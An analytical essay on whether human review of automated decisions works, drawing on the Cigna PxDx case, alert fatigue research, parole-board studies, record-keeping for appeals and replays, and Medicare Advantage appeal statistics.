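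These points mean the typical harm is smaller, but they don't resolve the complaint about the review. The software's approval of 94% of claims doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6%. A doctor adds nothing to the software's work if a code mismatch is enough to settle a claim, but someone has to open the file if medical necessity also depends on the patient.

In March 2025, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of a lawsuit by patients continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did this by using PxDx. The court held that this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds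 on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. No statute discussed above sets a minimum review time, but the judge was willing to infer from the speed that no review had taken place.

The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Cigna's doctors worked this way. It also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, and found that PxDx had not been involved in three of their cases. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients' request to represent a wider class (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026).

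Fatigue has little to do with this case. Even a rested, conscientious doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so better breaks or training would not have helped.

### Repeated false alarms

People learn how often an alarm is right and respond accordingly. Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast stops getting up to look. An analyst who has cleared the same cash-deposit alert 50 times may clear the 51st without reading it.

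Hospitals and clinics have studied this problem closely because their software constantly warns doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss so many of these alerts. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much information to pick out what matters, or desensitised, so that an alert loses its effect as they get used to it.

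The researchers studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The acceptance rate for reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

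The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. But the data included no measure of time pressure, and a clinician with twice as many visits may have worked twice as many days, so this result doesn't show that time pressure is harmless.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation, in which clinicians respond well to a new reminder at first and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern, and it was for flu vaccination, where more patients have already had the vaccine as the season goes on. But six reminders are a small sample. An earlier study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

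Some "alert fatigue" may be a shortage of time, which may explain much of the 30% drop. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number of reminders, x, per visit, one more reminder would lower the acceptance rate from x/3.2 to x/4.2, a fall of 24%, even if their attention didn't change.

Ancker and colleagues could not check which alerts were right, so it is also unclear how many of the dismissals were mistakes. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug that the patient has taken safely for years is probably making a good decision, but may also dismiss the rare alert that matters. A March 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline, and in some hospitals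 they switched alarms off.

### Errors that are rare

Even with plenty of time and reliable alerts, a reviewer can miss errors because they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

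Some of these misses result from a reasonable strategy, because false alarms can easily outnumber catches when nearly all decisions are correct. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should override a decision only if the evidence is more than 49 times as likely to appear in a wrong case as in a correct one. A reviewer who follows this rule misses more errors but changes fewer correct decisions.

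*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who rarely see a target can get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

More time doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a later study, Wolfe and co-authors tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy helped people find rare targets more often. That remedy gave people short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms.

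The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to loan files, because judging whether a credit history makes sense is different from spotting a shape in a picture. But an underwriter who has confirmed 200 sound refusals in a row, like a baggage screener who rarely finds anything, has reason to expect nothing wrong with the next one. If that expectation makes underwriters miss more errors, a lender that uses better software to cut its wrong refusals from 20 per 1,000 to 5 would treat far fewer people wrongly, but reviewers would be less likely to notice each of the remaining 5.

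### Decline over a session

The most famous evidence that reviewers get worse as a session goes on comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by boards that worked in three sessions a day, separated by breaks for a snack and lunch. The boards ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session and almost never by the end. The researchers cautiously suggested that the cause was mental depletion, in which judges tired from making decisions choose the easiest option, leaving the prisoner in prison.

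This explanation assumes that the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined 227 further decisions, interviewed people involved in the hearings, and concluded that the order wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they controlled for lawyers, but didn't report whether it was as large as before.

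Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that sensible time management could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, and unfavourable ones took 5.2. A judge with five minutes left before lunch might therefore avoid starting a case that looks likely to overrun. Of every 100 cases, 36 would end favourably and 64 unfavourably. In Glöckner's simulation, only 12% of the favourable cases (about 4) would fit into five minutes, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones (about 29). Only about one in eight of the cases the judge could still hear would end in parole, even though the judge's standard for granting it had not changed.

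The size of the effect is also suspicious. Glöckner calculates that the reported drop equals a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual benchmark for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found a difference of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in Nautilus that no psychological mechanism could produce such a large drop and that people should stop citing the study.

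*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) used new data from the same boards and found a similar but weaker decline. The decline remained when the researchers analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and tests of Glöckner's predictions gave little sign that time management was the main cause. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the original study, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result. A prisoner's place in the queue probably made some difference, but there's no good reason to attribute it to hunger or to expect a drop close to 65% to zero elsewhere.

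In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou notes that writers on AI in law also cite the hungry judges study to answer worries about biased software. He objects that the evidence is too doubtful for this. Even if the finding were solid, it would be a better argument for shorter sessions than for replacing judges.

### Telling the four problems apart

A deployer can't tell from a falling override rate which problem it has, or whether it has one, since the afternoon cases may contain fewer errors. It needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. The most direct way to measure this is to plant test cases with known errors in the queue.

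| Problem | Pattern in the catch rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Lower on days with long queues, from the first case onwards | Give some reviewers fewer cases |
| Decline over a session | Falls during the session and recovers after a break | Randomise the order of cases |
| Repeated false alarms | Low for types of alert that are usually wrong, but normal for reliable ones | Remove the false alarms of one type |
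| Rare errors | Low all day, even with short queues and reliable alerts | Plant more errors |

Suppose a lender's reviewers catch 60% of planted errors on quiet days and 35% on busy ones, with no difference between morning and afternoon. The problem is a lack of time rather than fatigue, and scheduling more breaks would make it worse by leaving even less time for each case.

The parole dispute shows why a deployer running such tests should assign cases at random and stop reviewers from postponing the long ones. The deployer should also compare reviewers by the length of the queue they were given instead of the time they chose to spend, because a reviewer who finishes a file in one minute may have rushed or may have had an easy case.

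### Remedies and what they cost

**Planted test cases** are better for measuring how many errors reviewers catch than for helping them catch more. If 20 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, the lender must add 89 planted errors to raise the share of errors to 10%, which means about 9% more work. If reviewers catch 60% of the 89, the lender can be fairly confident that the true rate for errors of that kind is between 50% and 70%. Planted cases have a mixed record of making reviewers more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that using them didn't detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. The extra false alarms in Wolfe's experiment could also cancel out the gain. The reviewer in the previous section catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct decisions. If planted cases raised those figures to 80% and 4%, the reviewer would catch 4 more errors per 1,000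 decisions and make about 10 new ones. Planted cases also test only for mistakes that the deployer has thought of.

Adding a second reviewer doubles the cost of review. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of errors, only 16% get past both, but in practice the second reviewer will often miss the same difficult cases as the first. If either reviewer can override a decision alone, together they will also wrongly change nearly twice as many correct decisions.

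**Removing useless alerts** is the easiest remedy and addresses the cause of habituation. Ancker and colleagues recommend starting with repeated alerts for the same patient. They cite a hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists dismissed fell modestly, from 93% to 86%, after it retired the irrelevant ones. A bank could stop raising the same alert about a market stallholder whose cash deposits an analyst has already cleared. The stallholder could start laundering money later, so the bank should let the exemption expire or cancel it when the pattern of deposits changes.

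A daily cap of 40 cases per analyst protects the quality of each check, but it leaves 360 alerts a day unreviewed, which adds up to a backlog of 7,200 after 20 working days. A customer whose payment is blocked might prefer a hurried review today to a careful one in six months. A cap therefore works only with more staff or fewer alerts.

**Breaks and rotation** address decline over a session. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges. With thirty minutes of extra breaks, our analyst would complete two or three fewer full checks a day, which is worthwhile if the decline is real but not otherwise. Rotating staff between types of case may keep them more alert but reduces their expertise. If analysts need 15 minutes for unfamiliar alerts instead of 12, they can check only 32 a day.

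Deciding before seeing the software's output, which Colorado's draft rules encouraged, can reduce reviewers' deference to it. But this requires a full assessment of every case, which worsens a shortage of time. A reviewer with 1.2 minutes per file can also avoid that assessment by entering "refuse" every time. The extra work is not always worthwhile, since physicians in Everett's trial benefited from the language model whether they saw its output before or after making their own assessment.

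**Sending only uncertain cases to people** shortens the queue and makes errors more common within it, so reviewers should have more time for each case and be less likely to overlook the errors. The method fails when the software is confident but wrong. Suppose a credit report attributes a stranger's bankruptcy to an applicant. The score falls far below the threshold, so the software treats the refusal as a clear case and no reviewer opens the file. A lender using this method should also have people check a random sample of the confident refusals, though a reviewer who sees only the credit report may well make the same mistake.

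## Sign-off and version records

Our applicant's card statement reaches the appeals desk in September, six months after the refusal. By then the underwriter who confirmed it has left, and the lender has replaced its scoring model. The sixth premise of the usual argument is that the lender can still reconstruct the decision. To do that, the appeal reviewer needs the sign-off, which shows who approved the refusal and on what basis, and the version record, which shows the model, rules, thresholds and data used.

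### What a sign-off asserts

An underwriter who signs off a refusal asserts that they saw the evidence, had the authority to decide the case and accepted the outcome. Any of these can be false. The underwriter may have seen only the score, or company policy may reserve such cases for a manager. The outcome can also change after sign-off. Suppose the underwriter approves a refusal at 10:02, then a newer credit report arrives at 10:05 and the software recalculates the score and selects different reason codes. The letter sent at 10:10 carries the underwriter's approval but gives reasons the underwriter never saw.

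Sign-off records don't always show whether someone reviewed a case. A colleague may read the file and tell the underwriter that it looks fine without signing anything, and Cigna's doctors allegedly signed batches of claims without reviewing them. Signing without reviewing does more damage to an appeal. A reviewer who finds no record of a check knows to do one, but may skip it if a signature suggests that somebody already has.

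Many approval records can't show which of these happened. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) points out that a one-click approval shows that a person approved a decision but not what they checked. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved or which version of the policy applied. A useful sign-off would list the documents the underwriter opened, the exact letter they approved and the rule that gave them authority.

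### When a second signature adds a check

Some deployers require two people to approve a decision. Suppose 100 of a lender's refusals are wrong, and in 75 of them the file contains evidence of the mistake. The first underwriter catches 80% of those 75, or 60. A second underwriter who is equally good and works independently catches 12 of the remaining 15. Both miss the 25 refusals with no evidence of the mistake in the file, including the one based on our applicant's wrong card limit, and a third underwriter would miss them too. Asking applicants to confirm their data would probably help those 25 more than requiring another approval.

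Even the 12 extra catches depend on the two signers working independently. A second signer who sees the first signature may assume someone has done the checking, and the first may take less care because a colleague will look later. The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, a deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A lender could apply the same idea by hiding the first underwriter's conclusion until the second has recorded their own.

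Two-person approval can also protect an organisation's money, but the deployer will then want it in different cases. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a customer complaint in which an AI agent proposes a credit and a human reviewer changes the amount. The new amount exceeds a threshold, so a second reviewer has to consider it. A lender that applied a similar rule to outgoing money would never need a second signature on a refusal. To protect affected people, the lender would have to base the rule on the possible harm to them and require two signatures before, say, closing someone's only bank account.

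### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human in an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The title compares the operator, who protects the technology by taking the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators rather than on the systems they were trying to control.

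Our underwriter is in a similar position. They had no way to spot the wrong card limit, but if a newspaper reports the refusal, the lender can still name them as the employee who approved it.

One argument for sign-off is that people take more care when they have to answer for a decision. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support. In a simulated flight task, participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But they could check the automated advice against other instruments, and accountability won't help an underwriter notice an error if nothing in the file reveals it.

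A sign-off should cover only what the signer could check. A lender can fairly ask an underwriter to sign "I compared the applicant's documents with the credit report", but not "this refusal is correct". Others, including the executive who approved the threshold, the manager who set the caseload and whoever released the model, should sign for what they control. If 300 refusals later turn out to share one faulty data feed, the lender can find the person who approved that feed instead of disciplining 12 underwriters.

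Blame can also discourage reviewers from overriding decisions. An underwriter who expects trouble only after an override that goes wrong has good reason to confirm everything. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required deployers to protect reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by upper management in reviews that affected people request.

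### What a version record must contain

The table lists what our lender would need to keep.

| Item | In the loan case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | The credit report as it arrived, with the $2,000 limit | The agency may have corrected the limit since, so a new copy wouldn't explain the refusal |
| Model | The March scorecard and the code that calculates utilisation | The reviewer can use only the new model |
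| Threshold | 200 | Nobody can tell whether 188 was a pass |
| Policy text | The March lending rules, including any exceptions | Nobody can tell whether the underwriter could have made an exception |
| Code list | The codes, their wording and the reference profile used to rank them | The lender can't show why it gave these four reasons |
| Reviewer | The underwriter's name, authority and the documents they opened | The sign-off can't be tied to a person or to evidence |
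| Reason for the override or confirmation | "Nothing in the file contradicts the score" | An override based on a job contract looks the same as a favour to a friend |
| Time | When the report arrived, the model ran, the underwriter signed and the letter went out | Nobody can tell whether the signature covers the final letter |

A reviewer needs the stored model as well as its version number. If the lender records "scorecard 3.2" and then deletes scorecard 3.2, the reviewer knows which model the lender used to refuse the applicant but can't run it. The number can also mislead if someone changes the model without changing the number. A common safeguard is to record a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so the reviewer can check that the stored model is the one that ran in March.

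Bindschaedler and colleagues would also record which version of the display software showed the evidence to the reviewer. If the underwriter's screen in March showed card limits only on a second tab, a later reviewer who opens the same file on a redesigned screen in September could wrongly conclude that the underwriter had them in plain view.

### Replaying the refusal

With a complete record, the reviewer can test the applicant's claim as follows:

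1. The reviewer runs the March model on the stored inputs and gets the original score of 188. Any other result would mean that the record is incomplete or wrong.
2. The reviewer changes the card limit to $6,000 and leaves everything else alone. The software recalculates utilisation as 30%. Suppose this earns 32 points on the old scorecard instead of 18. The total is now 202, above the threshold of 200.
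3. The reviewer checks whether the application would have failed any other rule in the March policy, such as a cap on total debt. It wouldn't have, so the wrong limit caused the refusal.

The reviewer also has to keep the original date. The missed payment was eleven months old in March but is seventeen months old in September, and the old scorecard may give more points for an older missed payment. If the software calculates ages from today's date, the first step will probably fail.

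Now suppose the lender kept only the new model, which uses a different scale and a threshold of 210.

| Model | Score with the reported limit | Score with the true limit |
|---|---|---|
| March model, threshold 200 | 188, refused | 202, approved |
| New model, threshold 210 | 196, refused | 204, refused |

A reviewer with only the new model would see two refusals and tell the applicant that the card limit made no difference. A more lenient new model might lead to the opposite mistake by approving an applicant whom the old model would have refused even with correct data.

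A deployer that promises "replay" may be offering very little, because the word can mean several things. Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish four modes. *Playback* displays the stored record without running anything again. Two intermediate modes re-run the steps but use stored results for some or all of the outside data. A *live re-run* fetches everything afresh. Playback would let our reviewer see the file as the underwriter saw it, but couldn't show what a different card limit would have done. A live re-run would fetch September's credit report, which describes a different financial situation. The applicant needs the old model to run on the old report with only the card limit changed.

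### Which version should govern an appeal

The case for using the old version is that the appeal concerns a decision made in March. The lender applied the March model to everyone else who applied that month, so using it again treats this applicant the same way. It also stops a lender from defeating appeals by updating its model. An applicant who has spent weeks gathering evidence against the stated reasons shouldn't lose because the new version no longer relies on those reasons.

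However, the lender may have replaced the March model because it was inaccurate or discriminatory, and rerunning it would repeat the fault. The loan would also start in September, so if the applicant has lost their job since March, approving it on the old facts could hurt both the applicant and the lender.

The lender could instead use whichever version favours the applicant, but this gives people who appeal two chances to pass and everyone else one. Some would pass on appeal only because the two versions make different mistakes.

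It is better to use the old version to judge whether the refusal was wrong, and present circumstances to decide what to do about it. If the replay shows that a data error caused the refusal, the lender should approve the loan unless the applicant's finances have materially worsened, even if the model has since changed. When the applicant objects to the model itself, for example because it used a forbidden factor, the old version is useful evidence but shouldn't decide the appeal. The reviewer can change that factor to see whether it affected the outcome, then use a corrected model or judge the application personally.

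Colorado's August draft defined reconsideration after a data correction as repeating the decision-making process with the correct data, but it did not specify which version to use. If the software might have malfunctioned, the review could include fixing it first.

### Three proposed designs

Three papers from 2026 propose better ways to record what reviewers do. They concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but the methods could also apply to loan decisions.

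Bindschaedler and colleagues want approval to be a condition for acting, rather than just a record that someone approved. When a reviewer approves something, the system stores the exact content, the evidence shown, the policy version and the time in a log that allows additions but no changes. A separate program holds the only credentials for carrying out the action. Before acting, it checks that the content and policy version still match the approval and that the required review took place. At our lender, this program would block the 10:10 letter because it differs from the one the underwriter approved at 10:02.

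In the researchers' tests, the checking software correctly judged all 999 artificial workflows, accepting the sound ones and rejecting those with a missing or unsuitable approval step. Playback reproduced all 252,386 stored items whose content was in the records. These tests checked whether the software follows its specification. The researchers didn't test it against attackers or compare it with an approval system already in use, and they left two-person approval out of the design.

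In another experiment, they simulated a rule that let short, low-risk passages of machine translation skip human review. The rule avoided a further 8.2% of reviews, but in about 63% of those cases its decision differed from the human reviewer's. Because the log recorded which rule handled each passage, the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to this one. A lender with similar records could discover that a shortcut for "obvious" refusals was letting errors through.

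Shahid and colleagues observe that when a person edits an AI agent's draft, many systems save only the final text. Their protocol, CHAP, stores the edit itself, with the reviewer's reason and a hash. They call such an edit an "override" and treat a rejection as a separate event. This usage matters for the override rates discussed earlier, because an edit can leave the outcome unchanged. If a lender counts an underwriter's spelling correction in a refusal letter as an override, it will overestimate how often its staff disagree with the software. CHAP also distinguishes a reviewer's explicit refusal to decide from a failure to respond.

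CHAP is still a draft. Its two published implementations pass the same technical tests, which is evidence that different organisations could exchange such records, but not that reviewers would make better decisions.

Akhtar and Freeman propose storing the arguments for each possible decision, with their sources. In their invented example, a company has to classify why an air-conditioning unit failed. The evidence at first slightly favours a faulty sensor over a loose damper linkage, by 0.907 to 0.839 on the system's scale. A reviewer notices that the bulletin about faulty sensors doesn't cover this unit's serial number, and rejects the argument based on it. The reviewer also adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor didn't help. The score for the sensor falls to −1.016, so the loose linkage becomes the favoured explanation. Because the system keeps the arguments and the edits, an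 auditor can recalculate the result without running a language model again.

In our loan case, the system would store "utilisation is 90%", with the credit report as its source, and the reviewer would reject it by citing the card statement. Later readers of the record would see which fact changed the decision. The scoring is less convincing, because Akhtar and Freeman chose the starting scores themselves and acknowledge that evidence can be counted twice when two arguments come from the same document. If a credit report produced both "high utilisation" and "low available credit", one wrong limit would look like two reasons to refuse. Their existing software overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time, so it doesn't yet keep the full history they call for. They haven't measured whether the design improves decisions or how much work it adds.

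### Record duties in Colorado and the EU

The Act that the Colorado General Assembly passed this year requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after each decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. Those records "may include" version identifiers and changelogs (lists of what changed between versions). The wording is firmer for developers, whose records "include" both. Developers must also notify deployers of material updates.

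The Act doesn't treat a company as a developer if it builds a system only for internal use, so a lender that writes its own scorecard has only the weaker duty. It would still be wise to record the version, because a person who gets an adverse outcome can request the version number, the system's name, its developer, the types and sources of personal data used, and instructions for obtaining and correcting that data. The Act doesn't require the lender to correct a score, so our applicant could get the card limit changed while the 188 stayed on file.

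The retention periods also start at different times. A deployer's three years start at the decision, and a developer's start when the record is created. Suppose a developer writes the changelog for a model in January 2027 and a lender uses that model to refuse an applicant in December 2029. The lender must keep its records until December 2032, but the developer could delete the changelog in January 2030. Lenders that buy models should therefore get their own copies of the developer's records.

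The August draft rules went into more detail about human review. For each review, the deployer would have had to record the reviewer's identity, authority, training and access to information about the system, along with the times, the evidence available, the result and a written justification. The draft would also have let people obtain their score and every input about them. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department revised the disclosure and review duties in October and adopted the final rules in November. The August list is still a sensible starting point for a deployer designing its own records.

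The list's one weakness is that it covers evidence available to the reviewer, which could include a card statement in a folder that nobody opens. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers actually considered. The law firm Seyfarth noted in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that deployers may need information about individual decisions that their vendors don't currently supply.

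Federal law already gives our applicant some protection. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The requirement covers the credit report but doesn't expressly include the model.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks keep theirs under financial services rules. If a rejected job applicant complains in the seventh month, the employer may already have deleted its logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

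Under the Act, these logs are mainly for detecting risks and monitoring how systems perform. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a loan or a job application, a provider could meet the logging duty without storing everything an appeal reviewer would need. Deployers would do well to adopt both Colorado's longer retention period, which is better for someone who wants to challenge a decision, and the EU's automatic logging, which makes it more likely that a record was created.

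### What records cannot settle

A log can show that a reviewer opened the card statement at 2:03 and closed it at 2:07, but not whether the reviewer read it. Such logs are better evidence of a sham review than of a real one. Reviewers can also leave files open without reading them if the deployer rewards time spent on each file.

A written reason that refers to the evidence is harder to fake. "The report gives a limit of $2,000, but the statement shows $6,000" is difficult to write without comparing the two documents. But a language model can now produce that sentence from the file, so a deployer that lets software draft the reasons loses much of the evidence that reviewers compared the documents themselves. It could ask reviewers to write a short reason before they can use any such tool.

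Trade secrecy limits who can check the records. Colorado lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. Secrecy is a reason to restrict disclosure, but not to avoid keeping the records, since a regulator or court could examine the model without publishing it. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case, ruling that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's right of access.

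To replay refusals, a lender has to keep detailed financial records of people who never became its customers, which increases the damage if someone steals them. The GDPR also prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary. The lender could delete the records and keep only their hashes, but a hash can only confirm that a copy is genuine, so the lender can't replay the decision unless someone else has a copy.

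When our applicant proves that the limit is $6,000, the lender should correct the live file but keep the old $2,000 figure in the version record, marked as wrong. Overwriting it there would destroy the evidence of why the lender refused the loan. Only people who handle appeals and audits should have access to the old figure.

Some decisions can't be replayed exactly. A scorecard gives the same total every time, but a language model may give different answers to the same file, and an outside supplier may retire the version the lender used. If the old model is still available, the reviewer can run it many times. Suppose it refuses the applicant in 90 of 100 runs with the wrong limit and in 20 of 100 with the right one. The error clearly mattered, but the reviewer can't say what would have happened in March with the right limit. If a score in the gray band left the decision to an underwriter,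 the lender can show a new reviewer the same file with the correct limit, but that reviewer will make a fresh judgment rather than reproduce the underwriter's.

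## What happens when people appeal

Even a lender with perfect records will leave our applicant's refusal in place unless the applicant asks for a review. The seventh premise of the usual argument is that people appeal, and that the deployer corrects the error when they are right. In American health insurance, most people don't appeal, but most of those who appeal win. Neither fact shows how many of the original decisions were wrong.

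### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to the traditional US public insurance for older and disabled people. In 2024 they made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions and denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

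Appeals have become more common. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials. An older report by the US health department's inspector general, *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns*, found that people appealed only 1% of denials in 2014–16 and that insurers reversed 75% of the denials that were appealed. But the report also counted refusals to pay, so the two appeal rates aren't directly comparable.

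Appeal rates and success rates vary widely among insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. They won 51.0% of their appeals at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene.

The inspector general also examined requests for care after a hospital stay, using data from 19 insurers for June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together:

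| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The figures don't record whether software recommended these denials, so it is hard to tell how far they were automated. The best clue concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the requests for nursing facilities. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that the company uses an algorithm to decide on authorisations and the length of stays. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that naviHealth denied 14% of requests, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves,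 and that insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. If patients appealed all denials at the same rate, insurers must also have reversed a little over 90% of the appealed denials that didn't involve naviHealth, so the algorithm may have made matters worse but can't be the whole explanation.

Insurers dispute the reports. MedCity News (2026) quotes one advocacy group as saying that health plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations. AHIP, which represents insurers, says the reports ignore wide differences in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. Those differences may justify checking requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers reversed their decisions in 95% of the appeals.

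### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The success rate of appeals can exceed the error rate among all denials, because people who were wrongly refused may be more likely to appeal. The success rate of about 81% for Medicare Advantage appeals therefore doesn't show that 81% of all denials were wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly refused, 30% appeal, and so do 8% of the other 900. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they receive 30 + 72 = 102 appeals and reverse 30 refusals. The success rate is then 29%, although only 10% of all refusals were wrong. The other 70 wrong refusals stand because those people didn't appeal.

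Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of everyone else who appeals. With perfect reviewers, the overturn rate is

(e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

If some refusals are right and some are wrong, this equals e only when a and b are equal. The table shows 1,000 refusals under different assumptions.

| Wrong refusals | Wrongly refused who appeal | Others who appeal | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals that stand |
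|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 8% | 102 | 29% | 70 |
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 39 | 77% | 70 |
| 400 | 10% | 16% | 136 | 29% | 360 |

The lender in the second row might have written clearer letters that discouraged people with hopeless cases from appealing. Its overturn rate rises to 77%, although it makes the same mistakes. The lender in the third row has the same overturn rate as the first but leaves five times as many errors uncorrected. This could happen if the people it wrongly refuses are the least able to appeal.

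For Medicare Advantage, nobody knows a or b. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could range from 9% (if every unappealed denial was correct) to 98% (if every unappealed denial was wrong).

Insurers may also reverse a denial that wasn't a mistake when they made it. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the necessary documents. Or an insurer may give in for tactical reasons. If it upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's published quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to concede them. Conversely, a reviewer who confirms every decision produces an overturn rate of zero, however many of those decisions are wrong.

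Estimating the error rate requires a sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The HHS inspector general used this method on 247 prior authorisation cases in a 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. According to Pandya's summary, 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The report gives two common causes. Insurers applied criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, or said that documents were missing when the existing records were sufficient.

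An error rate of 13% is compatible with an overturn rate of 81% because successful appeals in 2024 amounted to only 9% of all denials. The sample gives a much better idea of how often insurers' denials are wrong, but it is now several years old.

### Platform decisions in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who disagree with a platform's decision about their posts or accounts can complain to the platform and then go to an independent dispute body. Users have appealed 165 million decisions to platforms since the law began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

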